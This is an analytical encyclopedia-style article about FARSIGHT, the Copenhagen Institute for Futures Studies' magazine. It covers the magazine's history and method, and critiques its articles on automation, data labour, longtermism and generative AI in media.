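# FARSIGHT, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, and its writing on artificial intelligence

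## The institute and its magazine, from FO/futureorientation to FARSIGHT

FARSIGHT is a quarterly magazine about possible futures, published by the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, a Danish non-profit think tank that also sells advice to organisations. The magazine regularly covers artificial intelligence (AI), in articles on automation, machine-made media, the power of technology companies and threats to humanity's survival. The institute's field, futures studies, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferred futures. Its practitioners call themselves futurists, and most decline to predict what will happen. The magazine's articles on AI also tend to avoid predictions, which makes it hard to judge their accuracy afterwards.

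### The institute and its income

The institute was founded in 1969 on the initiative of Thorkil Kristensen, a professor, former Danish minister and former secretary-general of the OECD, according to the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' page *The Institute*. UIA's yearbook entry *Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS)* gives the year as 1970. The institute describes itself as independent of commercial and political interests and says that all its profits go to further research and non-profit work.

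Companies and public bodies pay the institute for scenario planning, risk assessment and similar services, and its *Futures Partnership* page displays the logos of AXA, IKEA, McDonald's, H&M and Sony. The institute also sells a course on using AI in foresight work as part of its *Organisational Training* programme. Two staff futurists, Sofie Hvitved and Bugge Holm Hansen, teach the course, and Hvitved also writes about generative AI for FARSIGHT. The institute therefore has a commercial interest in readers finding AI important, though not in any particular verdict on it.

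### FO, SCENARIO, FARSIGHT

The magazine SCENARIO ran for about twelve years between an older publication, FO or futureorientation, and FARSIGHT. Some accounts wrongly describe FO as turning directly into FARSIGHT.

FO was still running in March 2009. Bengtsen, Bjerre and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunities in crisis*, a report on the financial crisis for the institute's members, asked readers to write articles about new social movements and promised that the institute's futurists would pick the best one for FO. It is uncertain when FO's first and last issues appeared, and whether SCENARIO replaced it or ran alongside it for a while.

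SCENARIO started in 2010, according to Totally Dublin's *Magnified* (2018), an interview with its editor-in-chief, Morten Grønborg. It's Nice That's *Scenario is the magazine about trends, visions and possible futures* (2018) names Grønborg as founder, working with the astrophysicist Klaus Æ. Mogensen and the designer Sigrun Gudbrandsdottir. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Appearances* (2010) supports the start date, listing an interview with Grønborg for SCENARIO on 30 September 2010. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' profile *Morten Grønborg* dates his editorship from 2009 to 2022, which may include the preparations for the launch. The profile also confirms that SCENARIO became FARSIGHT, describing it as the institute's international print magazine, "now Farsight".

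The year of the renaming, 2022, is inferred from event dates and issue numbers. On 3 February 2022 the institute launched what its *Futures seminars* page calls "our last SCENARIO Report", and before a seminar on 24 May it had presented a FARSIGHT publication on the future of work. However, "last" may only mean "latest", and the SCENARIO Reports were a separate series from the magazine. The issue numbers also suggest 2022. An article from FARSIGHT's Issue 15 appeared on the podcast in January 2026. If that issue came out in the autumn of 2025, the first issue of the quarterly would have come out in the spring of 2022.

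Much of the staff stayed on after the magazine changed its name. In 2018 SCENARIO had a core team of four, as Grønborg told Stack in *Scenario issue 02:2018* (2018), and drew on the institute's futurists and on outside researchers and business people. Casper Skovgaard Petersen, then editorial manager, now heads the institute's research and publications. Sara Frostig is still art director, and August Leo Liljenberg is editor. The magazine's frequency may have changed before its name did. Totally Dublin called SCENARIO bi-monthly in May 2018, which is consistent with its second issue of the year appearing in March, while Watson (2020), in *Exploring the future with Scenario magazine*, called it quarterly.

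FARSIGHT comes out four times a year, and each issue has a theme, such as generative AI for one in 2025 and the future of knowledge for Issue 15. Resident futurists write analyses, and freelance journalists and outside experts supply features and interviews. Shops and newsstands sell it in fourteen countries, including Denmark, the UK, Brazil and China. Readers can also get it through a membership, which the institute's *Futures Membership* page prices from 700 Danish kroner a year before tax and shipping, and which gives access to an archive that includes SCENARIO. A separate podcast carries conversations and narrated articles. The credits in the institute's *FARSIGHT* podcast feed show that staff produce many of the narrations with ElevenLabs, a generative AI tool for synthetic speech.

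### Foresight and forecasting

*Using the future*, a SCENARIO report from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies published in the pandemic years, defines two similar-sounding terms in its glossary. Forecasting means making probabilistic statements about the future from past and present data. Strategic foresight means looking at many futures to make better decisions now. Its main tool is the scenario, a snapshot of one plausible future among several. Futurists usually build scenarios by picking two important uncertainties and crossing them in a grid.

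A hypothetical hospital board is deciding how much to spend on AI by 2030. It does not know whether the law will let AI systems treat patients without a doctor's approval, or whether small clinics will be able to afford the systems.

| | A doctor must approve | AI may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Every clinic can afford it** | Every doctor has an assistant, and doctors' time is still the bottleneck | Routine care leaves the hospital |
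| **Only large hospitals can afford it** | Modest savings at a few large sites | Large hospitals take patients from small clinics |

The board asks which spending would make sense in all four boxes and which early signs would show where things are heading, rather than which box is most likely.

A forecaster would commit to something narrower: a 20 percent chance that by 31 December 2030 Danish law will allow an AI system to prescribe medicine without a doctor's approval. On 1 January 2031 anyone can check. A common yardstick is the Brier score,

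(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 20 percent forecast scores 0.64 if the law passes and 0.04 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 each time. A single score means little. A few hundred of them separate good forecasters from bad ones.

The grid has no equivalent, and the 2009 report shows why that matters. Bengtsen and colleagues crossed fast or slow adjustment to the crisis with renewed growth or stagnation, then told four stories, full of checkable details, as if looking back from early 2014. In "A serious hangover", share prices rose strongly in the second half of 2009. In "New world order", the West stagnated while Asia boomed. Only "Global capitalism's checkmate" had a government bond crisis, which came with deflation, protectionism and no growth anywhere in the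 world.

Share prices recovered from the spring of 2009, Asia grew much faster than the West, and several euro countries ran into a government-debt crisis from 2010 while the world economy kept growing. A reader can therefore find something that came true in three of the four stories. But the report gave the stories no probabilities, so there is no way to say whether it did well. A defender of the method can reply that the stories were meant to help firms plan, and that a firm that had thought about a bond crisis in 2009 was better prepared in 2010, however likely the crisis had seemed. That is a fair reply, but testing it would mean comparing the decisions of firms that used the scenarios with those of firms that did not.

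### The editorial principle and its critics

FARSIGHT's editors work from the rule that "the future can never be predicted" and that several possible futures exist at any time. They want readers to see that they have some say in what happens, and a single confident forecast can hide that.

The institute does not quite follow this. In its research, it assumes that "relatively certain" driving forces, which it calls megatrends, carry the past into the future, and its glossary gives globalisation and economic growth as examples. Calling a trend relatively certain is a forecast without a stated probability. Grønborg also took credit for spotting trends early. Asked for examples by Totally Dublin in 2018, Grønborg said that SCENARIO had covered self-driving cars and the ethics of AI before the mainstream debate, and had described "Oil below 50" as a plausible scenario years before it happened.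 The oil example is very weak evidence of foresight without a count of the plausible scenarios that never happened.

Forecasters have complained about this for a long time. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Idea Futures*, objects that society rewards pundits for good stories and for supporting one another, and too little for being right. He proposes letting people bet on disputed questions and treating the odds as the best expert consensus. The political scientist Philip Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, a US-government-funded programme that had thousands of people predict things like election results and defaults. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, summarised the early finding that some people really are good at this and that practice helps, so "never" is too strong for questions of that kind.

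The evidence is much thinner for rare events with large consequences, which include many of the things people most want to know about AI. Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews the methods and concludes that all of them, including prediction markets, have fundamental weaknesses for such events. The futurist Jamais Cascio prefers scenarios, but admits that audiences drift towards the one they like and sometimes ignore the others.

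### Two articles on prediction

Petersen took up Hanson's side of the dispute in FARSIGHT's *Wisdom in Wagers*, which the podcast ran on 13 January 2025. It is about prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar and costs 67 cents implies a probability of about 67 percent. These markets have since grown, and Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* mentions that some of the wagers are about AI.

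Petersen presents the argument for prediction markets, which is that people with good information bet more confidently, so prices should move towards the truth. Economists set up the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988 after polls had misjudged Jesse Jackson's run for the Democratic nomination, and the markets correctly predicted that year's presidential election. Petersen cites a 2008 study in which the Iowa prices came closer to election results than polls did 74 percent of the time, though the evidence for the markets' advantage was weaker on the eve of the vote. The article also explains Hanson's "futarchy", in which markets guide decisions. For example, employees might trade on what the share price would be if the board sacked the chief executive or kept them, and the board would choose the option with the higher price.

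Petersen weighs this against the risk of manipulation. Two blockchain firms found that wash trading, meaning sham trades that imitate activity, made up at least a third of the $2.7 billion bet on the 2024 US election on Polymarket, the largest platform. Politically motivated bettors may also have moved the odds. Petersen still writes that Polymarket was "vindicated", because it gave Donald Trump a 67 percent chance when most forecasts called the race even, but one election cannot show that. On the Brier measure, where lower is better, Polymarket scored 0.11 and an even-odds forecast 0.25, but Polymarket would have scored 0.45 if Trump had lost. The markets need to be judged over many elections, and the Iowa study is much better evidence for them than the Trump result.

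In 2003 the US government dropped a plan for a market in geopolitical risks after critics called it a betting parlour for coups and terrorist attacks. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz defended the plan. They argued that a contract on Iraq buying uranium from Niger would have been almost worthless before the invasion, and that the low price might have made the government hesitate. Petersen answers that officials already knew much of the intelligence was contested or flawed, and used it anyway. That seems right, and it limits the usefulness of scenarios as much as that of any forecast, since officials can ignore both.

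Petersen concludes that the markets will remain "little more than glorified gambling platforms" unless someone can design away their flaws. This doesn't answer the forecasters' main complaint, because forecasts can be scored without money. The article cites Tetlock as a critic of experts and a supporter of deregulated markets, but it doesn't discuss the Good Judgment Project or how anyone would score a magazine of scenarios.

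A year later the magazine came closer to that question. FARSIGHT's *The Prediction Problem*, from Issue 15 and on the podcast on 7 January 2026, opens with the standard case for modesty. In 1830 the Swedish navy planted more than 300,000 oaks for shipbuilding, and when they were ready in the 1970s, warships were made of steel. The American futurist Herman Kahn foresaw decades of free-market growth but missed jihadism, pandemics and climate change. (Even the success is hard to grade, since "growth and free markets" is a loose target.)

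The essay then departs from the editorial principle, arguing that whether prediction is possible depends on the subject and that distance in time is a poor guide. Geologists can say roughly where the continents will be in 80 million years. The climate then is easier to predict than the climate 5 million years from now, because the nearer one depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit. By that reasoning, AI is hard to predict at almost any range, because its course depends so heavily on what companies and governments choose to do.

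The essay recommends scenarios, but says that some are more plausible than others and that judging which is part of a futurist's job. This accepts most of the forecasters' position, since such a judgment can be wrong and a percentage would let readers check it. The essay stops short of percentages and doesn't mention a decent reason to hesitate, which is that a scenario bundles many claims. Five independent details with a 70 percent chance each have only a 17 percent chance of all coming true. But a futurist could give each detail its own probability. In 2009, for example, "a crisis in European government bonds by 2012" would have made a good forecast.

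### Robots and AI before FARSIGHT

The institute's earlier writing treated smart machines mostly as a convenience. In the 2009 report, Bengtsen and colleagues imagined people responding to the crisis by living more simply, with technology's help. They described a robot vacuum cleaner that would save time and energy for more meaningful things and home computers that would reduce commuting, but no jobs lost to robots.

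By 2018 the tone was more mixed. Grønborg expected people's surroundings to adapt to them intelligently, which could make their lives easy but could also bring surveillance, manipulation and control. Grønborg named AI and the use of data as both the most exciting and the most frightening thing about the future, and said the outcome was "up to us, the humans".

*Using the future* covers the use of AI in futurists' own work. Its article on the "augmented futurist" looks at combining human judgement with the analytical power of AI to gather information faster and in more depth. The report also describes fleets of self-driving buses and shared cars and discusses who would build the infrastructure and what would get strangers to share a ride, but it doesn't estimate when the fleets might arrive or how likely they are.

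## Automation and longtermism, 2022 to 2024

Many services that look automatic depend on workers the customer never sees. Some read thousands of posts and mark the violent ones so that software can learn to recognise them. Others rank a chatbot's draft answers or step in when a system cannot settle a case.

In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, FARSIGHT published Petersen's interview with the author Phil Jones about "microwork", online piecework made up of very small tasks. The magazine returned to the subject on 16 June 2023 with *The Cybertariat*, an article by Bjørnhof, Petersen and Liljenberg that it described as a look at "human-powered automation and the hidden side of the digital economy". "Cybertariat" combines "cyber" and "proletariat", and the labour researcher Ursula Huws had used the word for a book twenty years earlier.

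Jones's own case against microwork appears in *The Mechanical Turk* (Verso Books, 2021). Amazon named its microwork site Mechanical Turk after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, and Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Such sites class their workers as freelancers, contractors or even "players", and Jones argues that this deprives them of their rights and bargaining power.

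Later research suggests the problem has lasted. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025) describes how content moderation and data labelling have moved to poorer countries, especially in Africa, where the work is insecure. It cites a report in Time that Kenyans who labelled data for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. Five of the eight authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, so they know the work closely but also have a stake in the dispute.

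Insecure work adds to the problem of low pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi describes months "on the bench", with no steady income and no idea when work would resume. The journalists Arends and Cleary add that some people who now train AI systems hold graduate degrees. They also cite a survey in which 42.1 percent of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in the world. None of this shows how many such jobs exist or whether the number is rising.

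### Office work and the work ethic

Six months before *The Cybertariat*, Petersen and Liljenberg wrote about the other side of automation in *ChatGPT and the Mass Production of Office Work*. FARSIGHT published it on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They argue that inventions change society when many people use them, which may be long after their invention. The mechanical loom took decades to spread through industry, while ChatGPT had a million users within a week. Office workers also need far less training to use ChatGPT than textile workers needed for new machinery.

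The two writers also notice a flaw in the comparison with the loom, which is that mill owners bought the looms and hired cheaper workers to run them, whereas anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT. It is as if every artisan had received a power loom and a way to sell the cloth. The writers still think skilled office workers could plausibly lose their position as the artisans did, with repetitive, high-volume jobs most at risk.

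In the near term, they expect people and AI to work together, as in radiology, where they report that a doctor and an AI diagnose cancer better together than either does alone. They add that a machine cannot judge the quality of a solution as a person can "unless it becomes sentient". This is the weakest step in the article, because they don't explain why checking an answer should require sentience. Language models now check and correct much of their own work, and this has not required anyone to settle whether they are conscious.

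They also expected language models to reduce the number of people "needed in the loop". But training the models also created work for people, as the Kenyan evidence shows. Copywriters can lose work in one country while labellers gain badly paid work in another. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies calls it an open question whether automation will destroy more jobs than it creates.

FARSIGHT's *Freedom From Work*, which the podcast appears to have run as "Free From Work" in October 2023, uses automation mainly to introduce the question of why people still think of work as virtuous. The article, illustrated with the AI image generator Midjourney, opens with two figures as signs that jobs are already running out: the share of American men of prime working age who neither work nor look for work has doubled since the 1970s, and manufacturing jobs have fallen by 30 percent since 2000. The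 first figure is about right, but the fall in manufacturing jobs was about 25 percent by 2023, and was partly caused by competition from imports.

Peter Fleming, a business school professor, goes further and tells the magazine that "the demand for labour just isn't there anymore". This was wrong as a description of the time, since American unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout 2023, close to its lowest level in fifty years. Fleming makes a better point about job quality when he says that many service workers need two or three jobs to get by.

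Most of the article is about the benefits and drawbacks of leisure. John Maynard Keynes expected a 15-hour working week by about 2030, and the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt still thinks it will come. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that everyone would thrive without work, paid or unpaid, because people need to feel needed. A 2018 study found that working Americans' satisfaction with life began to fall once they had more than two and a half free hours a day. That finding is weak evidence about a society in which machines do most of the work, because it covers only people with jobs.

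### Torres against Sandberg

Petersen and Liljenberg turned from the next few decades to the next few billion years in FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, which the podcast ran on 24 April 2024. Its subject is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because future people count and may be very many. They interviewed a critic, the philosopher Émile Torres, and a defender, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed that same month. (Sandberg returned for a long podcast interview in February 2025.)

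Before turning against longtermism in 2019, Torres wrote for the Future of Life Institute, worked for some months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was a visiting scholar at Sandberg's institute. All three organisations worked on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Torres argues that if future people count as much as living ones, and there may be trillions of trillions of them, any suffering today is tiny by comparison. A small cut in the risk of extinction could therefore outweigh enormous present harm, and Torres fears that "true believers" could use this reasoning to justify violence. Sandberg replies that he has "never encountered any longtermist who condones violence". He says that longtermists constantly argue among themselves about extremism and the paradoxes of near-infinite value, while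 hardly anyone outside the movement cares about these debates.

This is reassuring about the people Sandberg has met, but Torres worries about what the reasoning permits. The philosopher Crary put the objection more carefully in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* in 2023. Crary grants that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures and that some actively oppose them, but objects that even these longtermists offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against their own calculations. A longtermist can answer that people have rights no calculation may override, and William MacAskill, the movement's best-known philosopher, does reject doing serious wrong for the sake of the long term. But such a limit doesn't follow from the calculations themselves, and Petersen and Liljenberg don't ask Sandberg where he would set it.

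Torres also cites Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich and the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. A movement that was both utopian and apocalyptic led the rebellion, which killed more than 30 million people by Torres's count. Sandberg answers that any ideal can turn harmful, since religions have caused wars and the search for justice led to the Gulag. He wants critics to look at what people "actually believe and do" instead of treating the most extreme version as the whole idea.

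Neither Torres nor Sandberg offers evidence on the question that matters, which is whether longtermism carries a higher risk of violence than other large moral causes. Torres picks utopian movements that ended in slaughter and leaves out those that founded a few communes and faded away, so the examples cannot show how often utopian thinking leads to violence. Sandberg's answer is too general, since it would excuse any ideology.

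Another criticism is that longtermists have a narrow idea of a good future. Torres calls their outlook an extension of "techno-capitalism", which was created by white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley and treats value as something to maximise, much as a company treats profit. Sandberg says longtermists also care what kinds of lives people can live, and he regards calculations about vast populations mainly as an academic exercise. Because nobody knows what future people will want, he would keep the future open by preventing extinction, permanent totalitarianism and the "lock-in" of one set of values.

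This is Sandberg's best reply. It gives a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on filling the galaxy with people. It also loses much of the original argument's force, because the trillions of future lives made existential risk seem to outweigh everything else.

Finally, Torres doubts that anyone can plan for a future that distant. They compare it to driving along a winding road at night, where a driver who steers by what lies three miles ahead will crash. Sandberg answers that people should spread their effort across different moral views, so that "at least half of the effort" does some good whichever view is right.

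Torres is talking about ignorance of the facts, but Sandberg's reply here is about disagreement over values. Sandberg's earlier point about openness is a better answer, because a driver can avoid going off a cliff without knowing where the road leads.

The near-infinite values that Sandberg mentioned also make hedging difficult. Suppose a donor thinks one moral theory has a 1 percent chance of being right and another has a 99 percent chance. Under the first theory, one project is worth a trillion lives. Under the second, a different project is worth a million. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 10 billion lives for the first project and 990,000 for the second, so the first gets the whole budget. To split the money as Sandberg suggests, the donor has to divide it in proportion to each theory's probability and ignore how much is at stake under each, which may be sensible but means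 giving up the usual expected-value method.

### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Torres's main example of where longtermism leads is a March 2023 Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky had earlier popularised the idea that AGI may arrive without a clear warning, or "fire alarm", which leaves little room to wait and see.

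Torres fairly summarises Yudkowsky as arguing that AGI would probably kill everyone and that states should be willing to attack data centres in countries that refuse to comply, even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems. He wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

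Torres then adds the rationale that nuclear war might kill 5 billion people, but the other 3 billion could carry on and perhaps build utopia. This calculation is not in the Time article, but Yudkowsky expressed a similar idea on Twitter. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to form a viable population, which would leave a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the post.

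Petersen and Liljenberg's wording is less careful than Torres's. They write of a "violent first-strike response" and of "pre-emptive war", and many readers will take a first strike to mean a nuclear one. Yudkowsky later clarified that he meant conventional strikes by states to enforce an international agreement, and was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. A serious problem remains, because in the Time article he would apply the ban to countries that had never signed the agreement.

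The example also probably has little to do with longtermism. Suppose that bombing a data centre carries a 10 percent risk of a war that kills 5 billion people, or 500 million expected deaths. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the strike must lower the chance of extinction by more than about 6 percentage points to save more lives than it takes in expectation. If a trillion future people also count, and the survivors of a war could rebuild, a cut of about 0.05 percentage points is enough.

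Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so his conclusion could follow even if future people counted for nothing. It depends mainly on whether he is right about the danger and whether an airstrike would reduce it. Torres's worry about vast numbers applies much better to someone who would risk a war over a danger they consider tiny.

### What the TESCREAL label covers

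Torres treats Yudkowsky's position as following logically from a wider set of beliefs, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (improving humans with technology), extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space), rationalism (an online movement for better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism. Sandberg admits that he probably embodies all seven, which supports Torres's claim that the movements share people and ideas.

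Overlapping membership does not make one member's views the logical outcome of another's. Believing that future people matter leads to support for bombing a data centre only if a person also believes that AGI is very dangerous, that force would work, and that no moral rule forbids it. Many longtermists reject at least one of these beliefs. The label "longtermist" also doesn't predict which AI policy a person will support, because it covers people who want opposite things. Petersen and Liljenberg describe a split in Silicon Valley between effective altruists, who would slow AI down, and "effective accelerationists", who would speed it up. They trace both camps to a shared belief that technology will make or break humanity's long-term potential.

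Petersen and Liljenberg see part of the problem, and write that Torres's "conflation of moderate and radical expressions" invites criticism. But their own definition of longtermism, as a duty to do "everything we can" to maximise the number and wellbeing of future people, leans towards the radical end. Crary allows for more variety by describing threats to humanity's survival as "a moral priority, if not the moral priority". Someone who holds the milder view can also give money to fight malaria.

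Sandberg's claim that no longtermist he has met condones violence is also open to question. It implies that he either does not count Yudkowsky as a longtermist or does not count airstrikes by states as violence, and the article does not clarify which.

Torres does accept a moderate concern for the future. The article ends with Wales, where the law advises public bodies to consider effects over 25 years, and with United Nations plans to represent future generations. Torres approves of such "piecemeal change" and says that long-term thinking doesn't require maximising the population with digital beings in space. This view is close to Sandberg's wish to keep the future open, although he also hopes for a "postbiological existence".

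### Kurzweil's dates

Torres says their interest in the far future grew out of a Christian upbringing, and that Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) filled the gap when they lost their faith. Petersen and Liljenberg write that Kurzweil's book predicted runaway superintelligence by 2029, and that he has since changed the date to 2045.

This is a mistake. Both dates are in the 2005 book, and they refer to different events. Kurzweil expected a machine to match human intelligence by 2029, and set the singularity, when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humanity, at 2045. The error makes Torres's comparison with religion look stronger than the record supports, because it makes Kurzweil resemble a prophet who postpones the end of the world when it fails to arrive. Kurzweil has kept to both dates, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that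 by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person.

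## Generative AI and the media: the 2025 issue

In spring 2025, FARSIGHT devoted Issue 13, *The Generative Future*, to the media and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The editors describe the issue mostly by the people in it, as some design these tools, some push their limits, some are weary of them and some love them. They make no forecast, though they remark that generative AI "seems to be in the process of changing everything".

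The issue probably came out in March 2025. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies uploaded the cover to its web shop on 10 March, and the issue number also points to that spring. Two of the four articles discussed below, a conversation with the institute's own AI specialists and an interview with a BBC adviser, carry a note that they first appeared in Issue 13. The other two are an interview with Matthieu Lorrain of Google DeepMind and an essay by Petersen on AI and thinking. They have no such note, but they fit the theme, and FARSIGHT's podcast ran them on 18 March and 7 April, so they very likely come from the same issue. (On 10 March it ran "The Tech Coup", about the power of technology companies.)

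### Liquid content

"Liquid content" is media that AI can recast in other formats, lengths or styles for each audience. In FARSIGHT's *The Anything-to-Everything Future Is Here*, Hvitved presents it as a return to an older way of telling stories, in which storytellers changed a tale to suit their listeners. Writing let stories spread but fixed their wording, and mass media fixed them further. Social media platforms then began showing different people different items, and generative AI can now change the content of each item.

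Hvitved's example is the television series *Emily in Paris*, which a viewer in Spain might watch as "Paolo in Barcelona", with different places, cultural references and character arcs. A feature film could also become a highlight reel, or an illustration a video game. Some of this was already possible. ElevenLabs could turn a text into a conversation between artificial podcast hosts, and Google's Genie 2, then in development, could build an explorable 3D scene from one image.

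The magazine's AI narrations are a modest version of this. Ten of the eleven articles narrated on its podcast between January and September 2025 credit ElevenLabs. One of the ten is the Lorrain interview, which mentions ElevenLabs turning text into audio. The eleventh article is Petersen's essay on what people lose by handing their thinking to machines, which Petersen read aloud.

Lorrain, creative lead for generative media research at Google DeepMind, expected AI-generated video to improve as quickly as language models had a few years earlier. The prediction was a good one, as Google's Veo 3 was producing video with matching sound by May 2025.

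Lorrain expects people to keep providing the intention behind a work while AI suggests ideas, story structures and visual styles. The creator would also decide what about the work may change. In Lorrain's example, a story may run for anywhere from 20 minutes to three hours. The 20-minute minimum works only if the service showing the story respects it. A viewer who wants a five-minute version can ask another company's tool for a summary, and Lorrain doesn't explain what would prevent this.

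Lorrain also sees a use for hallucinations, when a model makes something up. While Lorrain was working with a well-known filmmaker, an AI mistakenly put a torchlight inside a helmet, and the filmmaker loved the surreal effect. Hallucinations can help a filmmaker, who can keep the good ones and discard the rest, but someone reading an automatically rewritten news article usually can't tell which details are made up.

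One of Hvitved's two worries is "AI slop", a flood of low-quality material with an environmental cost, much like fast fashion. Lorrain replies that social media had this problem before AI, that AI will also increase the amount of high-quality work by making it easier to produce, and that the tools will need fewer resources.

All of that can be true without solving the problem. If good and bad work both grow tenfold, a reader has ten times as much bad work to get through. And if an image takes a tenth of the energy but people make twenty times as many, total energy use doubles.

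The other worry is that creators will lose control of their work, which the article calls potentially dangerous in journalism. Lorrain replies that a finished version will still exist, because it is whatever the audience sees, "even if it might be different for you and for me". That may satisfy a novelist, but it doesn't help a news editor, who is responsible for what a report says and can't check every version of it.

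Lorrain works for Google, which develops and sells these tools. The article mentions that Google is one of many companies in the field. Hvitved asks who all this is for, but not what Google gains. Lorrain answers that it lets more people express themselves and that he loses many of his own ideas for lack of time.

### Foresight at the BBC

A public broadcaster has more reason to worry about liquid content, because part of its job is to give a country shared facts. On 21 April 2025, FARSIGHT published online "Foresight at the BBC", Hvitved's interview with Antonia Kerle, chief technical advisor in the BBC's research and development department. Kerle asks whether broadcasters can still help to maintain "a shared reality and a shared truth", and says that nobody at the BBC has the answer yet.

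In FARSIGHT's *How the BBC Uses Foresight to Prepare for an AI-mediated Future*, Kerle says the biggest risk is AI "gatekeepers" that stand between broadcasters and their audiences. Someone who asks a search engine about the news may read an AI-written answer and never visit the BBC. AI recommendations on streaming services can also keep people from finding its programmes. Kerle ranks this risk above disinformation because "if audiences can't find us, we don't exist".

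The institute led a scenario project on generative AI for the BBC, and part of the interview is about how it went. Kerle's background is in benchmarking and economic forecasting, which depend on particular data sets and assumptions. Scenarios let the group consider more possibilities, and Kerle was struck by how small changes in policy or AI capabilities led to very different outcomes. The scenarios also helped colleagues who thought AI would change everything talk to those who thought it wouldn't matter, because both could agree that AI was an important uncertainty.

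Kerle says that the project shaped the department's strategy and guided the future work plan of the BBC's generative AI programme. This is better evidence for the method than the general claims of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, because Kerle names decisions that changed. But Kerle is a satisfied client talking to the consultants, who also use the interview to promote their work. The institute's page about the project links to the interview just above an advertisement for its course on AI and foresight. The project is internal to the BBC, so outsiders can't see the earlier plans or judge whether the new ones are better.

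### Hvitved and Holm Hansen

In FARSIGHT's *Seven Questions for Two Futurists*, the institute's two AI specialists both expect AI to become part of nearly everything. Bugge Holm Hansen, head of innovation and technology, calls it "an invisible layer across all aspects of society" that affects government, power and how people perceive reality. Hvitved uses the institute's term "AI-mediated" for activity in which AI stands between people and information, decisions or each other. Hvitved thinks this would change how people share knowledge and make decisions.

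Holm Hansen says it is not a futurist's job to predict AI's course, but Holm Hansen and Hvitved both go on to make predictions, without giving dates or probabilities. Hvitved says "we're moving towards a future" in which AI agents select and verify the news and shape its stories, and expects such agents to help people with all parts of their lives, much as Google Maps helps them find their way.

The discussion of the metaverse shows how such claims become impossible to test. The interviewer asks why people no longer talk about it, a few years after Meta declared it the future. Hvitved answers that the word really means the continuing convergence of physical and virtual life, which will develop over the next five to ten years and never be complete. Almost any new gadget counts as progress under that definition, so no outcome could show that the metaverse had failed.

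Holm Hansen separates "slow" from "fast" foresight. Fast foresight uses AI to find patterns in large amounts of data and summarise them. Slow foresight aims at a deeper understanding, and Holm Hansen thinks AI still struggles with the ambiguity and speculation this involves. Models learn from what people already know, so they may repeat familiar ideas about the future. That worry is reasonable, though futurists learn from existing knowledge too. A fair test would have a panel compare the originality and usefulness of scenarios without knowing whether futurists or AI wrote them.

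Hvitved, who is more relaxed about working with AI, planned to make an AI clone in 2025 that could give presentations, and asked whether it matters who answers "if the message and intent is still mine". Holm Hansen is happy to experiment with clones, but wants them to challenge their owners instead of mirroring them.

Hvitved and Holm Hansen differ most clearly over power. Asked about people who are anxious about AI, Hvitved says they are right to be, but fears that anxiety will lead to the "false belief that we can stop AI development with heavy regulations", and that people will therefore not bother to help build the systems. Holm Hansen is more troubled by who is building them now, "a handful of private companies with little transparency, accountability, or democratic oversight". Hvitved also mentions the lack of transparency, but as a reason to be careful about using the tools.

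Hvitved's argument is weak as a case against regulation. Few rules aim to stop AI altogether, and a country can regulate AI companies while its own engineers build systems. Addressing Holm Hansen's complaint seems to require some kind of public control, but the interview doesn't cover what kind, or whether Hvitved would consider it too heavy.

Hvitved and Holm Hansen agree that media companies are too cautious and use AI mainly to save time and money. Hvitved expects journalism to shift from producing content to curating it, and trust to depend partly on AI's ability to check large amounts of information. Holm Hansen asks who will control that system, and warns that technology platforms will take over the market if news organisations don't act. Kerle also fears this, but building its own AI tools won't necessarily help a broadcaster if its audience takes its questions to Google's AI instead.

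### Petersen on information and thinking

Petersen is more sceptical in *Too Much Information*, asking whether generative AI threatens people's ability to think for themselves or whether that worry is the usual fear of a new medium.

Socrates complained that writing made people forgetful. Petersen points out that he was partly right, because writing removed the need for memory techniques such as the "method of loci", in which Greek and Roman orators memorised long speeches by placing facts in an imagined building. In the fifteenth century the Venetian editor Hieronimo Squarciafico welcomed the printing press as a way to preserve and spread knowledge, but feared that so many books would encourage superficial reading. Petersen adds that habitual use of GPS weakens spatial memory, and that search engines lead people to remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself.

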